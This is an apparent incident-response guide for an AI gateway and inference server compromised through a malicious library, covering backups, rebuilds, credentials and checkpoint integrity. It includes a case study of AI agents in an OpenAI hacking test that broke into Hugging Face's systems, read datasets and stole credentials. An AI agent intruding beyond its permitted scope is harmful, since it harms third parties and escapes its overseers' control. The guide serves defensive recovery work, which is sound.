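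The earliest possible entry is the earliest time that the evidence does not rule out, which can be well before the first known sign of the attack. Build logs show when a machine installed a malicious version, and the registry shows when that version became public. Dates on the infected machine's files are weaker evidence, because malware can change them.

The search should include machines that showed no symptoms. Nelson and colleagues warn that if the owner searches only the obvious targets, the attack may continue indefinitely on other machines.

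### Cleaning in place or rebuilding

To clean a machine in place, the owner deletes the malicious files and reverses the known changes. To rebuild it, the owner erases the disk and reinstalls everything from trusted copies. The times in the table are rough guesses for one server at the example company.

| Method | Time | What can remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleaning in place | Hours | Any copy or change that the search missed |
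| Rebuilding on the same hardware | One to three days | Malicious firmware, and anything malicious in the restored data |
| Replacing the hardware | Days to months, depending on supply | Anything malicious in the restored data |

Suppose cleaning takes an engineer half a day and leaves a 15 per cent chance of a second incident, while rebuilding takes three days and leaves a 2 per cent chance. If a second incident would take 30 days of work, the expected work is 0.5 + 0.15 × 30 = 5 days for cleaning and 3 + 0.02 × 30 = 3.6 days for rebuilding. Rebuilding initially takes 2.5 days longer, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a second incident by more than 2.5 ÷ 30, or about 8 percentage points.

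The 15 per cent is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If an analyst has read all the malicious code and knows that it ran without administrator rights for ten minutes, 3 per cent might be fair, and the expected time for cleaning falls to 1.4 days. But if the code could download further programs, as LiteLLM's March malware could, nobody can learn everything it did by reading it, so rebuilding is the better choice.

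The example company already rebuilds its gateway every week, so a rebuild takes little extra work. But the usual script installs the newest version of every library, which is how the malicious one would have arrived. The engineers have to pin versions first and build on a machine that the malware could not reach. Nelson and colleagues also recommend fixing the root cause before returning a restored system to production.

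Erasing a disk does not change firmware. If an administrator starts a firmware update from the infected machine, the old firmware may help carry out the update and could fake a successful result. NIST's firmware guidelines, SP 800-193 (2018), therefore call for a recovery mechanism that relies on a protected component and can restore an authentic image even after an attacker has corrupted the main firmware. An owner should find out before an incident which servers and accelerators have this mechanism. If a device lacks it, the owner can ask the maker to rewrite the chip, or replace the device. Nelson and colleagues accept that the hardware of every compromised system may need to be replaced after a highly sophisticated intrusion whose full methods remain unknown.

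### Replacing credentials

The owner should revoke old keys as soon as the infected machines are isolated, but put new keys only on rebuilt machines. If a machine hasn't been rebuilt, the malware may steal the new keys too.

The company should first replace the credentials for accounts that can create other credentials, such as the owner of a GitHub organisation or the administrator of the company's login system. An attacker who still controls one of these accounts can issue new tokens as quickly as the company revokes the old ones. The company should also replace every secret that the malicious code could have read, whether or not a log shows the theft. Finally, somebody should try each old key from a clean machine to confirm that the service refuses it. LiteLLM had marked its leaked master key for revocation in May, and such a test would have revealed that the key still worked.

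### A worked example: installed on day 10, found on day 24

The example company backs up its systems every night at 23:00. At 09:00 on day 10, the weekly rebuild installs a malicious version of a library that LiteLLM uses. The rebuilds on days 17 and 24 fetch the same version. At 11:00 on day 24, a security company publishes a warning, and by 11:20 the engineers have paused the gateway's virtual machine and cut the vLLM server's network connection.

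The company has to assume that all 14 backups from day 10 to day 23 contain the malware or its effects. The newest backup it can consider restoring is from day 9. If the company kept only 14 backups, it would have deleted that one on the night of day 23, about 12 hours before the warning. Because it keeps 30, it can still choose between the day 9 backup and older ones.

But the malicious version had been public since day 8. If an engineer's laptop installed it then, the attacker could have used the laptop to reach the gateway before the rebuild, and the day-9 backup would be suspect too. The company finds no trace of the library on any laptop, and network logs stored on a separate server show no contact with the attacker's domain before day 10, so it accepts the day-9 backup. If the logs were less complete, it would be wiser to use the day-7 backup and lose two more days of changes.

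Malware may also have altered an old backup after the company made it. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for corruption and known traces of the attack before using them. The gateway could add backups but not change existing ones, and the day-9 backup still matches a hash that the company recorded elsewhere that night.

Suppose the company had started its planned fine-tuning run on day 6 and saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained weights, every evening at 22:00. An attacker with the gateway's stolen credentials could have changed the storage that holds the checkpoints.

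| Item | What the company may restore | What it must discard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operating system, vLLM, LiteLLM and libraries | Fresh copies from the publishers, at pinned versions | All installed copies, and every container image built since day 10 |
| Gateway database | Users and settings from day 9 | Every stored key, and accounts created since day 10 |
| Publisher's model | A new download of the commit in use on day 9 | The copy on the vLLM server |
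| Fine-tuning checkpoints | Those from days 6 to 9 | Those from day 10 onwards |
| Agent memory, and skills the agent wrote | The copies from day 9 | Everything written since |
| Plug-ins | Approved versions, downloaded again from the marketplace | Installed copies and their settings |
| Saved conversations | Those up to day 9 | Later ones, for training purposes |

Whether the company can use a file depends on its source as well as its date. A plug-in released on day 15 can be acceptable if the company downloads it again and reviews its hooks, because the new copy never passed through the infected system. An agent's memory has no outside publisher, so the company has only the backup. It should restore the whole day-9 file instead of deleting recent entries from the current one, since malware could have changed an old entry or backdated a new one.

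Discarding the later checkpoints wastes two weeks of computing, but the company could keep them only if it had evidence that nobody had interfered with them, such as a hash stored elsewhere each evening and a training machine the attacker could not access. Passing a test would not prove that the latest checkpoint is clean, and nobody has a reliable way to remove every possible backdoor from weights.

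Restoring the day-9 backup undoes about 14 and a half days of legitimate changes. Engineers can re-enter new users and settings by hand from the original requests, and keep the later conversations, marked as suspect, to answer customers' questions. To sort legitimate changes from malicious ones, they need both the backups and a record of who changed what. NIST's *Data Integrity*, a practice guide to recovering from ransomware and other destructive events, also covers auditing and reporting for this purpose.

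After the checks, the company puts the gateway back into service on day 28. It watches for connections to unfamiliar servers and sets alerts for any attempt to use a revoked key, which would show that the thief was still active. Because a month would be too short to catch malware as slow to act as Keenadu, the company plans 90 days of close monitoring. It keeps the evidence for longer than that.

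### Hugging Face's recovery in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that they entered on 11 July and that Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face published its first notice three days later. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had closed the entry points, rebuilt the compromised nodes (the machines in its clusters), and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It had also begun to replace other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens.

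The wider replacement was sensible. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the agents' traffic. Replacing only the credentials found by that search would have left most of the known stolen ones working. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials during its own investigation and asked for help revoking them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026).

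Hugging Face needed a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work. It then used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. The example company also has an open-weight model, but it runs on a suspect server, so the company would need a clean copy elsewhere.

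#### "Verified" and "no evidence found"

In its first notice, Hugging Face described its container images and published packages as "verified clean", but for public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the site) it reported only "no evidence of tampering". On 27 July it published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The last column of the table follows accounts of that reconstruction by noze and Dubach, and the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

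| Subject | First notice, 16 July | Technical timeline, 27 July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Container images and packages | Verified clean, with no method given | They match the expected hashes |
| Source code | No separate finding | The agents had write access; the review found no unauthorised changes |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | Unaffected, apart from access to five datasets |
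| Customer data | Still under assessment | The agents read those five datasets and some records of search queries |

In the timeline, "verified" means that the images and packages match a reference. This is stronger evidence than a search that found nothing. But comparing hashes can't detect a change made before the build, and the agents had write access to source code. The verification therefore also depends on a search that found no unauthorised changes to the source.

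Hugging Face probably couldn't verify the public models in the same way. It knows what its own packages should contain, but each model's publisher decides what belongs in that model and may change it at any time. The company would have had to search its records for unauthorised changes instead. By 27 July it described other public models and datasets as unaffected in its summary, without the earlier "no evidence" wording. It didn't explain there how it reached that conclusion, so it may not have compared every file.

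Such qualifications easily disappear when others repeat a finding. noze writes that the agents never wrote to an internal database, while Dubach reports only that Hugging Face found no such writes from the nodes it examined. Dubach also records later corrections, including one to the duration. The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but only two and a half of those were spent inside Hugging Face's systems. In another incident, a two-day error could lead the system's owner to choose the wrong backup.

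#### What Hugging Face published

Hugging Face published the dates, representative commands, a description of what the agents had reached, and a count of about 17,600 actions, which includes only those it could recover. According to the summary that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own logs and some of the agents' logs, which its staff had retrieved from an outside machine while stopping the attack.

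On 20 July, Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) noted that Hugging Face had not publicly shared its indicators of compromise. Hugging Face has also removed or generalised the live credentials, hostnames and indicators in the animated replay that accompanies its timeline, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. It had to remove working credentials, but without exact indicators, other organisations can't easily search their own systems for the same traces.

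Neither noze nor Dubach mentions a published list of the hashes Hugging Face compared, or a public report from the outside forensic specialists who assisted it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) came out on the same day as the timeline. Hundreds of security chiefs had reviewed it, but reviewing a paper does not involve examining the machines.

A user can do part of the verification without relying on Hugging Face. If the example company has a backup of its model from before 11 July, it can compare those files with a new download of the same commit. A match would show that nobody had changed that model's files in between, but not whether anyone had changed other models on the site.

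### A model statement of findings

The example company could publish the following statement on day 28.

A malicious library ran on our gateway from 09:00 on day 10 until we paused the machine by 11:20 on day 24. We rebuilt the gateway and the vLLM server on day 25. Two engineers who had not worked on the rebuild then made these checks:

| What we examined | Reference | Method | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
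| Program files on the gateway and vLLM server | Hashes of the publishers' releases, recorded on a separate machine on day 25 | We compared the disks from another machine, with both systems shut down | Day 27 | All files matched |
| Model weights | The publisher's hashes for the commit in use on day 9 | We hashed every file | Day 27 | All files matched |
| Settings, agent memory and agent-written skills | The day-9 backup | We compared every line | Day 27 | We found 12 differences, all of them changes that our engineers had re-entered |
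| Engineers' laptops | Indicators of compromise published by day 26 | We scanned the disks from a trusted USB system | Day 26 | We found no match |
| Old credentials | A list of all 41 keys that the gateway could read | We tried each key from a clean machine | Day 26 | The services refused all 41 |

We did not examine the firmware of the vLLM server or its accelerators, or test the model for backdoors. We did not check whether the publishers' own releases contain malicious code. We have not reviewed the conversations saved between day 10 and day 24, and we have excluded them from training. The attacker may have copied data that our logs do not show. These findings apply to the systems as they were on the dates in the table.
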